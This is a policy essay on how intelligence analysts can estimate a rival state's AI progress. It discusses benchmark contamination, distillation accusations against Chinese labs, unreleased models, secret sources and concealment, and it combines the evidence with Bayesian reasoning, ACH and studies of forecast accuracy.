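Developers can make a model look better than it is by training it on questions like those in well-known tests, or by publishing only the results they like. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, which Z.ai had never seen, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61. Such a gap can arise without cheating, because public test questions spread across the internet and end up in everyone's training data. Unpublished tests are the best remedy, though an evaluator who sends questions to a developer's servers may reveal them to the developer.

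Weak elicitation produces the opposite error. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its set-up to each of them. A state that seriously wanted to use such a model could train it further for the purpose or build better software around it. Even a careful evaluator's results vary somewhat between tests. In CAISI's own report of 8 July, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench. In the joint test two weeks later it scored 24.4 percent, presumably because something in the set-up had changed.

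"Equal conditions" is also ambiguous, since it can mean equal tokens or equal cost. AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, but at advertised prices a full attempt at its main network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. At equal cost, V4 Pro would get about 70 attempts for each one by Opus. More attempts can make up for much of a model's weakness. K3 completed the network attack in one of ten tries, against six or seven for the best American models. If its true success rate is 10 percent, an attacker who can try ten times has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. However, the simulated company had no defenders, and a real one might notice the failed attempts.

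### Copied abilities

Tests show what a model can do but not how its developers achieved it. They may have distilled a stronger model, which means training their own on its answers and, where possible, its reasoning. American companies have accused Chinese ones of this for some time. In June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access its Claude models (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*).

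In September the government itself made the accusation, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). (CISA is the federal cyber-defence agency and is separate from CAISI.) The three agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and listed the American models that several of the companies had used.

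The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core, but scale alone doesn't establish this. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a tenth of one percent of that. However, a model can learn far more from a page of a stronger model's worked reasoning than from a page of ordinary web text, so a small quantity might still matter a great deal.

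The dates are a more serious problem. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models". The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, both months after the original V3 and R1. DeepSeek could have used some of the later models for updated versions of R1 and V3, but Sonnet 4.5 came out too late even for the updates that CAISI tested that September. It also came out after the period the agencies give, "late 2024 and mid-2025". The agencies may have better evidence that they can't publish, but the list does little to explain the original R1.

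China rejects the accusation. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributing China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the claims a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry. The six companies did not immediately respond to Shepard's news agency, Bloomberg, though Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation explains their progress. None of these denials addresses particular accounts or models. Distillation also happens in the United States. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

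In November, the House committees drew on the agencies' work and found that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models. They also added a classified annex. "Apparent" is misleading if it suggests that the abilities aren't real. A model that learned to write attack software from Claude can attack a bank just as well as one that learned by itself, so a government worried about what the rival can do now should not discount abilities because they were copied.

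Copying matters for estimating what the rival could do alone. ANI's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities* summarises the agencies' argument that distillation lets Chinese companies keep up without the same investment in research, computing and electricity. If so, a company that matches a seven-month-old American model might take much longer to reach that level without American models to learn from. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said that, because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". That doesn't follow, because a developer can copy to reach a certain level and then improve the model by its own methods, or combine the strengths of several American models in one.

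An evaluator can look for independent ability by testing skills that a rival had little opportunity to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests in the rest of its title that distillation may explain K3's poor results in exploit development. This is plausible, because American companies' safeguards block many hacking requests, leaving less to copy. GLM-5.3 is evidence of independent ability if it really equals Mythos Preview at building attacks, because Z.ai can hardly have reached that level by distilling Mythos Preview, which was never on general release. The agencies do report that Z.ai distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but CAISI found both much weaker than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

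The months after American companies tighten access could provide a better test, because the lag should grow if Chinese progress depends heavily on copying. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling to obtain other models' reasoning. But the United States restricted rented chips at almost the same time, so an evaluator who sees the lag grow won't know which measure caused it.

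### Models the rival has not released

The largest error comes from models that nobody outside the rival's laboratories can test. American companies have had private models months before the public could use anything comparable. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. It published test results for its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released o3 the following April. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, but the public had to wait until June for Fable 5, which offered only some of the same abilities.

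On these examples, a foreign analyst who tested only public models would have judged the American frontier to be two to seven months behind its true position. If the frontier advances 15 index points a year, seven months is nearly 9 points. The lead of private models over public ones also varies by task. In CAISI's July report, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on ExploitBench against 41 percent for GPT-5.5, which was already public, but the two were about level on PortBench and GPT-5.5 did better on the hacking puzzles.

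Even a test of a private model soon goes out of date. AISI tested Mythos Preview before its deployment and then received a newer version, which was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. An allied government had therefore underestimated Anthropic's best model, even though it had the company's cooperation and made no mistakes.

The effect on the lag depends on how long each side holds its models back:

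real lag = lag between released models + leader's holding time − follower's holding time.

By adjusting the lag from seven months to nine, ChinaTalk in effect assumes that American companies hold their models before release for about two months longer than Chinese companies do. That would be the case if, for example, the Americans held theirs for three months and the Chinese for one. If the Chinese instead held theirs for six months, the seven-month gap between released models would mean a real lag of only four months.

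Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by only two weeks, but foreign analysts may have to wait longer for later Chinese models. The House committees report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If a Chinese company keeps its next model private for six months, the gap between released models will grow by up to six months, even if the company's research has not slowed.

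## Using secret reporting and the knowledge of one's own laboratories

A foreign agency could correct for such a delay if it learned when the Chinese company had finished the model. Secret reporting is most valuable for facts like this, which people inside a laboratory know but outsiders can't measure. A source in the company, an intercepted message or a defecting engineer might reveal that a model finished training in March and that its developers think it equals the best American one.

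To estimate the lag, the analyst needs the rival's secrets and also needs to know how long American companies hold back their own models. Washington can find out the latter by asking the companies.

### What secret reports could add

Failed training runs are also hard to detect from outside. Suppose satellite images show a data centre's cooling fans turning for three months, and an analyst calculates how large a run the site could have completed in that time. If the run failed in the second month and the engineers had to start again, the analyst would overestimate the rival's progress even though the images and the arithmetic were correct. A source in the building could prevent that mistake by reporting the failure.

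Secret reports can also reveal intentions, such as whether a new cluster will train a frontier model or serve cloud customers. Uncertainty about this causes the false alarm in Arnold's example. Intentions can change soon after a source reports them, however.

Sources also have their own motives. Before the Iraq war, a defector known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile germ-weapon laboratories, which he later admitted inventing. American agencies relied heavily on his account, though it reached them second-hand. An AI engineer who wants asylum or money also has a reason to invent a breakthrough.

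The public rarely sees official reporting on a Chinese laboratory. In February 2026, according to Arab News, a senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew. Two months earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the news site The Information had reported that smugglers dismantled Blackwell servers abroad and shipped them to China for DeepSeek. Readers can't tell whether the official had separate evidence or whether both accounts go back to the same person.

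### Why raw reports need technical readers

Secret reports about AI can be as easy to misread as the evidence about Iraq's aluminium tubes. If a source in a Chinese laboratory reports that its latest training run "doubled efficiency", the source could be describing a major discovery or a routine correction.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined claims of this kind about optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Researchers had claimed that new optimisers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. Many of the claims of a twofold speedup came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, changing a single setting made AdamW up to twice as fast.

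Wen and colleagues found that the best alternative optimisers were about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW in the smallest models, but only 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the gain in a frontier model might be smaller still. They also found that one optimiser can be ahead partway through training and behind at the end, so a source who reports halfway through a run may describe a lead that later disappears.

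Suppose the analyst had estimated the Chinese run at 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming that the chips did useful work at 40 percent of their rated speed. The report could change that estimate in several ways:

| What the source may have meant | Revised estimate of effective compute |
|---|---|
| A new method halves the compute needed for a full-sized model | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| The method did so in small models, but the gain shrinks to 1.1 at full size | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
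| Engineers corrected a setting that other laboratories already had right | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Utilisation rose from 20 to 40 percent | 10²⁶ FLOP, because the analyst had already assumed 40 percent |

If methods improve threefold a year, a true doubling equals about seven and a half months of progress, while a 1.1-fold gain equals about one month. Some gains grow with model size, as the transformer's apparently did, so an analyst can't discount every result from a small model. A technical reader would ask what the laboratory had compared the run with, how large the model was and whether training had finished. A reader without that background might pass the word "doubled" on to the head of government without those details.

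### Calibrating an estimate with domestic knowledge

Domestic laboratories can tell analysts what a given amount of compute achieves with unpublished methods. Suppose an American company trained last year's best model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using methods that are now public. With its private methods, it could now reach the same level with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth as much. Suppose also that analysts believe the rival can carry out a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

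If the rival has only the public methods, its run would have a quarter of the effective compute of last year's American model. If it has found equivalents of the private methods, its run would have 1.25 times that model's effective compute and could slightly surpass it. Learning whether the rival has those methods would narrow this range most, so the analysts can ask the agencies to look for signs of them. The true figure could be higher than this range if the rival has discovered something that the American company has not.

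Before releasing its first reasoning model in 2024, OpenAI told American officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Energy Department, that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors (The Washington Times, 2025). DeepSeek released R1 about five months later. OpenAI had estimated the time well, but its head of government partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, said the company had not expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese.

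Senator Mark Warner said that R1 also caught the intelligence agencies "off guard", according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. Yet DeepSeek had put a preview of R1 on its public website in November 2024, two months before the full release. The agencies might have needed someone with the technical knowledge to assess the preview more than they needed a spy. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that a later model, Kimi K3, also took Silicon Valley by surprise in July 2026.

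Chip companies can also know a good deal about a rival's training. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) describes records obtained by John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee. Moolenaar wrote in a letter that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support and had credited R1's performance to a close fit between the algorithms, the software and the H800 chip. Nvidia's engineers could presumably have explained much of this to American analysts, but Moolenaar's letter came a year after R1.

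### Mirror-imaging and interested advice

Experts who rely on their own experience are prone to *mirror-imaging*, the assumption that a rival reasons and builds as they would. In 1943, British officials had reports and photographs of a large German rocket. Britain's military rockets burned solid fuel. Specialists calculated that a solid-fuel rocket able to reach London would weigh dozens of tons, so some doubted that the German rocket existed. The rocket, the V-2, burned alcohol and liquid oxygen and weighed about 13 tons. The British assessment improved after officials consulted Isaac Lubbock, an oil-company engineer who had worked on a liquid-fuel rocket motor.

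Export controls make the same mistake likely in AI. Mike Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told The Washington Times that Chinese engineers short of chips would look for solutions that American laboratories had less reason to seek. An American expert might therefore dismiss a method that makes sense on Chinese hardware.

Researchers can disagree for this reason even when they publish everything. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested many of the same optimisers as Wen and colleagues but ranked them differently. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is how much text each group processed between updates to the model, which probably depended on the chips each had. An agency could reduce the risk by consulting people who have trained models on scarce or unusual hardware, as well as people from the richest laboratories.

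Companies may also benefit from a particular answer. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and its partner committee consulted frontier developers for their November report on Chinese models, and those developers would gain from restrictions on Chinese competitors. The developers can see suspicious accounts on their own services, so their evidence is hard to replace. But they are less authoritative on how much of China's progress came from copying. Chan argues that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in papers from Chinese laboratories.

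Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it wants to sell to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, advises the president on AI, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). Chinese executives disagree about how far behind their companies are. According to the Atlantic Council, in 2024 Kai-Fu Lee put his company, 01.AI, six to nine months behind the American leaders, while Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, thought Chinese companies were possibly two years behind.

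Analysts can ask companies for training records and test results and draw their own conclusions about the lag. They can also question companies with opposing interests. If a chipmaker that wants to sell to China and a laboratory that wants tighter controls agree on how fast a chip trains models, that agreement deserves more weight than either company's view of export policy.

### Bringing expertise into government

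Governments can hire technical readers, borrow them, give security clearances to outside advisers or send questions to national laboratories. Pay makes hiring difficult. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* notes that federal pay stops at around $250,000, far below what companies offer even an average AI specialist. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow people from universities and non-profits, but not from companies such as OpenAI, which hold much of the unpublished knowledge. Cleared advisers who still work for such companies know the methods but share their employers' interests. The Energy Department's laboratories have supercomputers, but most of their staff have little experience of training frontier models.

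CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But IFP puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. With $26 million, it could test new models but would have limited ability to influence what the intelligence agencies collect about foreign projects. IFP is campaigning for a larger budget, but Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, has also told Congress that CAISI could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026).

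Transformer reports that Britain's AISI has almost six times the funding of America's CAISI and more than three times the staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, apparently because it counts only CAISI's annual $10 million and leaves out a loan that Transformer includes. In 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director. The institute therefore has a leader who knows both secret reporting and AI, while Washington has to draw on several agencies for the same knowledge.

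CAISI has also lost leaders quickly. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House China committee, noted in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. In November the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, still had no permanent head.

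Transformer reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. Senator Ted Budd asked that month for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). CAISI did publish its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, but by November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Agencies can still use unpublished results, but outside experts can't check them for mistakes.

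Even officials with the right skills need access to current models, because an analyst who has used only last year's will find it harder to judge a rumour about a rival's next one. The cyber-defence agency CISA still did not have Mythos Preview weeks after its release, according to IFP. In 2025, Hindustan Times reported that many intelligence agencies were building their own software around companies' chatbots, and that this often left them far behind the latest public models.

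The government is trying to improve this. A presidential memo of June 2026 called for deeper partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Two months later, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, said it wanted access to all AI models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency has a key role in a new testing programme, but the programme is voluntary and its deputy director did not say which companies had joined.

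### Concealment and deception

Rivals and their companies may try to mislead anyone who studies them. Their reasons for doing so affect different evidence:

| Motive | Evidence it corrupts | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| A developer hides chips it obtained illegally | Its account of chip types, chip-hours and training costs | Its compute looks too small and its methods too efficient |
| A developer wants customers or investors | Its own test scores and claims of low cost | Its models look too capable or too cheap to train |
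| A state fears sabotage | Publications, release dates and official statements | The lag looks too long |

Understated compute can also lead an analyst to overestimate what a developer can do. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP but admits to only half of that, and the model performs as well as one trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP using standard methods. The analyst concludes that the developer's methods are four times as efficient as standard ones, when they are only twice as efficient. If a smuggling investigation later shows that the developer has enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the analyst will expect a model equivalent to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with standard methods, double the correct figure. An analyst who corrects the chip count therefore has to correct the efficiency estimate too.

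The official who accused DeepSeek of using Blackwell chips also expected the company to remove technical indicators that might reveal this. If the official was right, an analyst who finds no such indicators has learned little. But that expectation also makes the accusation hard to disprove, because its supporters can treat missing indicators as proof of concealment. Independent evidence, such as shipping records or a former employee's account, would be a better test.

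Claims exaggerated to impress customers are easier to catch once a model is public, because evaluators can test it themselves. A company's boast that it trained a model cheaply is harder to check, and the company may be making it both to impress customers and to hide how many chips it has.

The claim that a state would hide its AI progress for fear of sabotage is still largely a prediction. Such a state might order a company to release a weaker model and keep its best one private. A company that needs customers, investors and recruits would have reasons to resist the order, or at least to hint at what it had built. A government project with its own chips and staff could hide its progress much more easily.

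### Watching from Washington and from Beijing

An American analyst can download many Chinese models but sees little of the politics behind them, such as how close Beijing is to deciding whether to restrict foreign access. Public records help less than they used to. Researchers at the security company Recorded Future found Chinese military purchases of AI models and servers, but NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot* reports that they could not always tell the intended use, because China had tightened control over such information.

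People in closed systems can still be frank. At a conference in Beijing, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and start-ups said a Chinese company had less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Many of them deal with a shortage of chips every day, so their view deserves some weight. Yet companies that want more state support, or looser American controls, have reason to stress what they lack.

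An analyst in Beijing has nearly the opposite problem. American executives publish essays, their former employees talk to journalists, and Congress debates policy in public, but the companies keep their best weights and methods secret. Chinese intelligence therefore has the most to gain from access to the laboratories. Gladstone AI, an American company that studies AI security, claimed that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory, according to another article in The Washington Times (2025). The claim rests on interviews, and outsiders can't verify it. If it is true, Beijing may know more about some unreleased American models than parts of the American government do.

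People who spy on these laboratories may not be working for China. In October 2026, prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, of hiding a recording device in an office where staff discussed confidential plans (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). He has been charged but not convicted, and the published allegations do not link him to China.

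China's leaders could misjudge American AI progress even with good access to American laboratories. Chinese intelligence reports often reflect Communist Party ideology, according to the NZ Herald, so an accurate account of a laboratory could become less accurate before it reaches them.

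## Combining the evidence into one judgement

By this stage an analyst may have a chip estimate with a fourfold range, test results for the rival's released models, a list of researchers who have stopped publishing and a report from a source inside a laboratory. These come in different units and some support opposite conclusions, so the analyst cannot simply add them up. But each is more probable under some assumptions about the rival than under others, and the analyst can estimate these probabilities and combine them.

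### From evidence to a probability

The analyst begins by writing down hypotheses that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. If the head of government fears a hidden breakthrough, three may be enough: the rival's released models are its best, it has a better unreleased model that still falls short of one's own best, or it has an unreleased model that matches one's own best. An analyst who left out the second hypothesis would treat every sign of secrecy as a sign of a breakthrough.

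Each hypothesis then needs a *prior*, its probability before the analyst considers the new evidence. A good prior is based on how often similar things have happened. There is no long record of trailing states secretly catching up in AI, so the prior is partly a guess, and the analyst should record that it is.

For each piece of evidence, the analyst estimates how probable it would be if the hypothesis were true and how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false. The first probability divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Some evidence that looks impressive has a ratio close to 1. For example, a photograph of the cooling fans turning at Huawei's Horinger site would hardly help to show whether the company was training a frontier model.

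Before combining anything, the analyst marks which pieces may have the same origin, as the two public accounts of DeepSeek's banned Blackwell chips may. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives

final odds = prior odds × the likelihood ratio of each independent piece of evidence,

where the odds of a probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*). Finally, the analyst changes the doubtful inputs one at a time to see which of them alter the answer.

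### An invented example

Suppose a government's analysts give a prior of 10 percent to the hypothesis that the rival holds an unreleased model as good as the government's own best. They have four pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Probability if the rival has the model | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival seems to have too little compute for such a model | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |
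| Its released models are well behind | 30% | 75% | 0.4 |
| Several leading researchers stop publishing | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| A human source reports that the model exists | 30% | 10% | 3 |

The 10 percent in the last row allows for sources who lie, exaggerate or misunderstand. The 30 percent for the researchers' silence is an average. The analysts think silence has a 50 percent chance if the rival is hiding a better but still inferior model and 20 percent if it is hiding nothing, and they consider the second situation twice as likely. (A fuller calculation would carry all three hypotheses through separately, because each piece of evidence also shifts the balance between these two.)

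A prior of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. If the four pieces are independent,

final odds = 1/9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 2 × 3 ≈ 0.13,

which is a probability of about 12 percent. The evidence nearly cancels out, and the analysts end close to where they began.

Now suppose the rival's government has ordered its laboratories to keep their work secret. The researchers stopped publishing because of the order, and the source, a junior employee who heard about it, concluded that there must be something to hide. Both pieces of evidence then come from the same order, so the analysts should not count it twice. If they keep the source's report and ignore the halt in publishing, the probability falls to about 6 percent. If they distrust the source and keep only the halt in publishing, it is about 4 percent.

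With a 10 percent threshold for action, the government would act only if its analysts had treated all four pieces of evidence as independent. The silence and the report together multiply the odds by 6 if they are unrelated and by 3 if they are really the same evidence. They would have to multiply the odds by more than 5 to bring the probability above 10 percent, so even a modest overlap keeps it below. The agencies therefore have reason to find out how the source came to believe in the model, which may be cheaper than another round of satellite images.

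The prior matters as much:

| Treatment of the evidence | Prior 5% | Prior 10% | Prior 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four pieces independent | 6% | 12% | 23% |
| Researchers' silence dropped | 3% | 6% | 13% |
| Source's report dropped | 2% | 4% | 9% |

Without the silence as evidence, the result exceeds 10 percent only if the prior is above about 16 percent. Two sensible analysts could easily disagree about whether the prior should be 10 or 16 percent. They can't settle this with the calculation, but they can use it to see that the prior is the source of their disagreement.

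### Writing the judgement down

The American directive on analysis, Directive 203, was published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must express likelihood in one of two sets of terms, and the directive strongly discourages mixing them:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5 to 20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20 to 45% | unlikely | improbable |
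| 45 to 55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55 to 80% | likely | probable |
| 80 to 95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95 to 99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

In the example, 12 percent and 6 percent are both "very unlikely". A president with a threshold of 10 percent could not tell from those words whether the analysts' estimate was above it. The directive doesn't forbid adding a number, and the idea is old. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began experimenting with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to an article in a CIA journal.

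Analysts should state their confidence in a separate sentence from the probability. The analysts in the example might write: "It is very unlikely (about 6 percent) that the rival holds an unreleased model as good as our best. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on whether the researchers' silence and our source's report have the same cause. If they don't, the probability is about 12 percent." Low confidence means that new evidence could change the figure a good deal, not that the probability is below 6 percent. The analysts could add that a second source, as reliable as the first and with separate access, would raise the figure to about 17 percent.

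The directive sets five general standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and it must meet nine standards of *tradecraft*, the working methods of the profession. These require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. They must also make their analysis relevant to its readers, argue logically, be as accurate as possible, explain any change from earlier judgements, and include visual material where it helps.

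Several of these apply to the example. The conclusion assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, so the analysts must state that assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should also name observations that would change their minds. But the directive contains no method for combining evidence, and no explicit rule against counting evidence from the same origin twice.

Agencies may not follow the rules closely either. One practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments said in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them used the directive's framework. He finds the scale restrictive and thinks an email or phone call to the reader is often more useful. If his experience is typical, readers should be careful about translating "likely" in an American assessment into 55 to 80 percent.

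### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Many analysts dislike giving numerical probabilities, and analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), devised by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, doesn't require them. The analyst draws a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and marks how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to +2. The analyst then ignores the positive marks and judges the hypothesis with the fewest negative marks to be the most likely. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the method particularly for controversial issues, because the table leaves an audit trail of what the analyst considered.

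In the invented example, analysts using ACH might mark the compute estimate and the released models at −1 each against the hidden model, and the silence and the source's report at −1 each against its absence. The two hypotheses would tie, as if they were equally likely, although Bayes' theorem gave the hidden model a probability of at most 12 percent on the same evidence. ACH doesn't use the 10 percent prior. As Dhami (2019) points out, the method departs from Bayes' theorem when the hypotheses have very unequal priors, which is usual when a government worries about something rare.

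Ignoring the positive marks also causes problems. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which ACH ranks a hypothesis with almost no support and one mild objection above a hypothesis with four pieces of strong support and one strong objection.

The same paper reports a trial in which 50 British intelligence analysts read about a detained man from one of four fictional tribes and judged the probability that he belonged to each. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. If the characteristics are independent, Bayes' theorem gives a 46 percent chance that the man is a Conda and an 8 percent chance that he is an Acanda. His characteristics fit the Acanda slightly better than any other tribe, and that tribe is improbable only because it makes up 5 percent of the population.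 An analyst who ignored population shares would therefore have ranked the least likely tribe first.

Half of the analysts had just learned ACH and were told to use it. They were better at recognising which characteristics were informative, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate and less consistent than those of the other half, and they made less use of the population shares. The trial was small, the analysts had only 14 months' experience on average, and each worked alone. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) notes that 80 percent of the untrained group drew a table like ACH's without being asked. The trial therefore compared ACH with a partly similar method.

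Real evidence is less tidy than a list of exact percentages. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) tested ACH with evidence that varied in the reliability of its source and the credibility of its content, and ACH still did not improve people's probability estimates.

Heuer's main aim was to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to rely on evidence that fits what one already believes. Dhami and colleagues gave 161 staff and students at a British university similar evidence in different layouts. Those who saw an ACH-style table were no less biased than might be expected without it. Those who saw the table with hypotheses in rows instead of columns were significantly less likely to show the bias. In a second study, most of 62 Dutch military analysts did not show the bias. In another trial, with 191 law students, both those trained in ACH and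 those who had only read about bias preferred questions that might clear the suspect.

Dhami and colleagues add that working through the table one row at a time discourages analysts from asking how pieces of evidence depend on each other. In the invented example, ignoring that dependence doubled the probability from 6 to 12 percent.

Each of these studies except the one with law students involved David Mandel or Mandeep Dhami, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be. But in 2018 Mandel and colleagues knew of no clear evidence that ACH makes probabilities more accurate, and their own trial produced none. An agency could still keep the ACH table as a record of which alternatives its analysts considered, and use likelihood ratios to weigh the evidence.

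### How accurate analysts and forecasters are

Few agencies measure the accuracy of their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, were able to do so for one division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat because it had put numerical probabilities in the internal versions of its reports. They compared 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa, made by 15 analysts between 2005 and 2011, with what happened.

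The Canadian analysts gave a probability above 50 percent to events that happened, or below 50 percent to events that didn't, in 94 percent of cases. Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The analysts scored 0.074, and their forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes. Senior analysts did better than junior ones. The most common error was too little confidence, particularly on difficult or important questions.

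The sample left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous, and about a sixth of all the unconditional forecasts because their wording was too vague to convert to a number. Counting the ambiguous outcomes as partly right or wrong raised the Brier score to 0.090, and counting the vague forecasts as 50 percent raised it to 0.097, both of which are still good scores. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts. The 2,013 worded precisely enough to translate into numbers were also accurate and underconfident, and the researchers found no support for the idea that analysts did well mainly because the topics were easy.

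This is encouraging for intelligence analysis in general, but less so for judging a rival's AI. One of the Canadian forecasts was that two countries were very unlikely to launch an offensive war within six months, and six months later the answer was known. Analysts who judge whether a rival had a secret model last spring may never learn if they were right. Mandel and Barnes scored only forecasts, and left out the quarter of judgements that explained past or current events.

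They also tried correcting the underconfidence with a formula that makes probabilities more extreme:

adjusted probability = *f* ^2.2 / (*f* ^2.2 + (1 − *f*) ^2.2),

where *f* is the original forecast. It turns 75 percent into 92 percent and 10 percent into just under 1 percent. The average distance from perfect calibration, meaning the gap between stated probabilities and how often events occurred, fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. A simpler version, which used only the division's own scale, changed every forecast of 10 percent to zero. That may improve the average, but it would be dangerous for a government whose threshold is 10 percent, because a warning at exactly the level that matters would disappear. Mandel and Barnes themselves advise other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

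Another way to improve accuracy is to combine many people's forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, led from the University of Pennsylvania, did this in a tournament for the American intelligence agencies. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) reports on more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. The participants knew more about politics than most people, and some consistently forecast better than others. Cognitive ability, open-mindedness, training in probability and working in a team all predicted accuracy. Teams did about 10 percent better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*.

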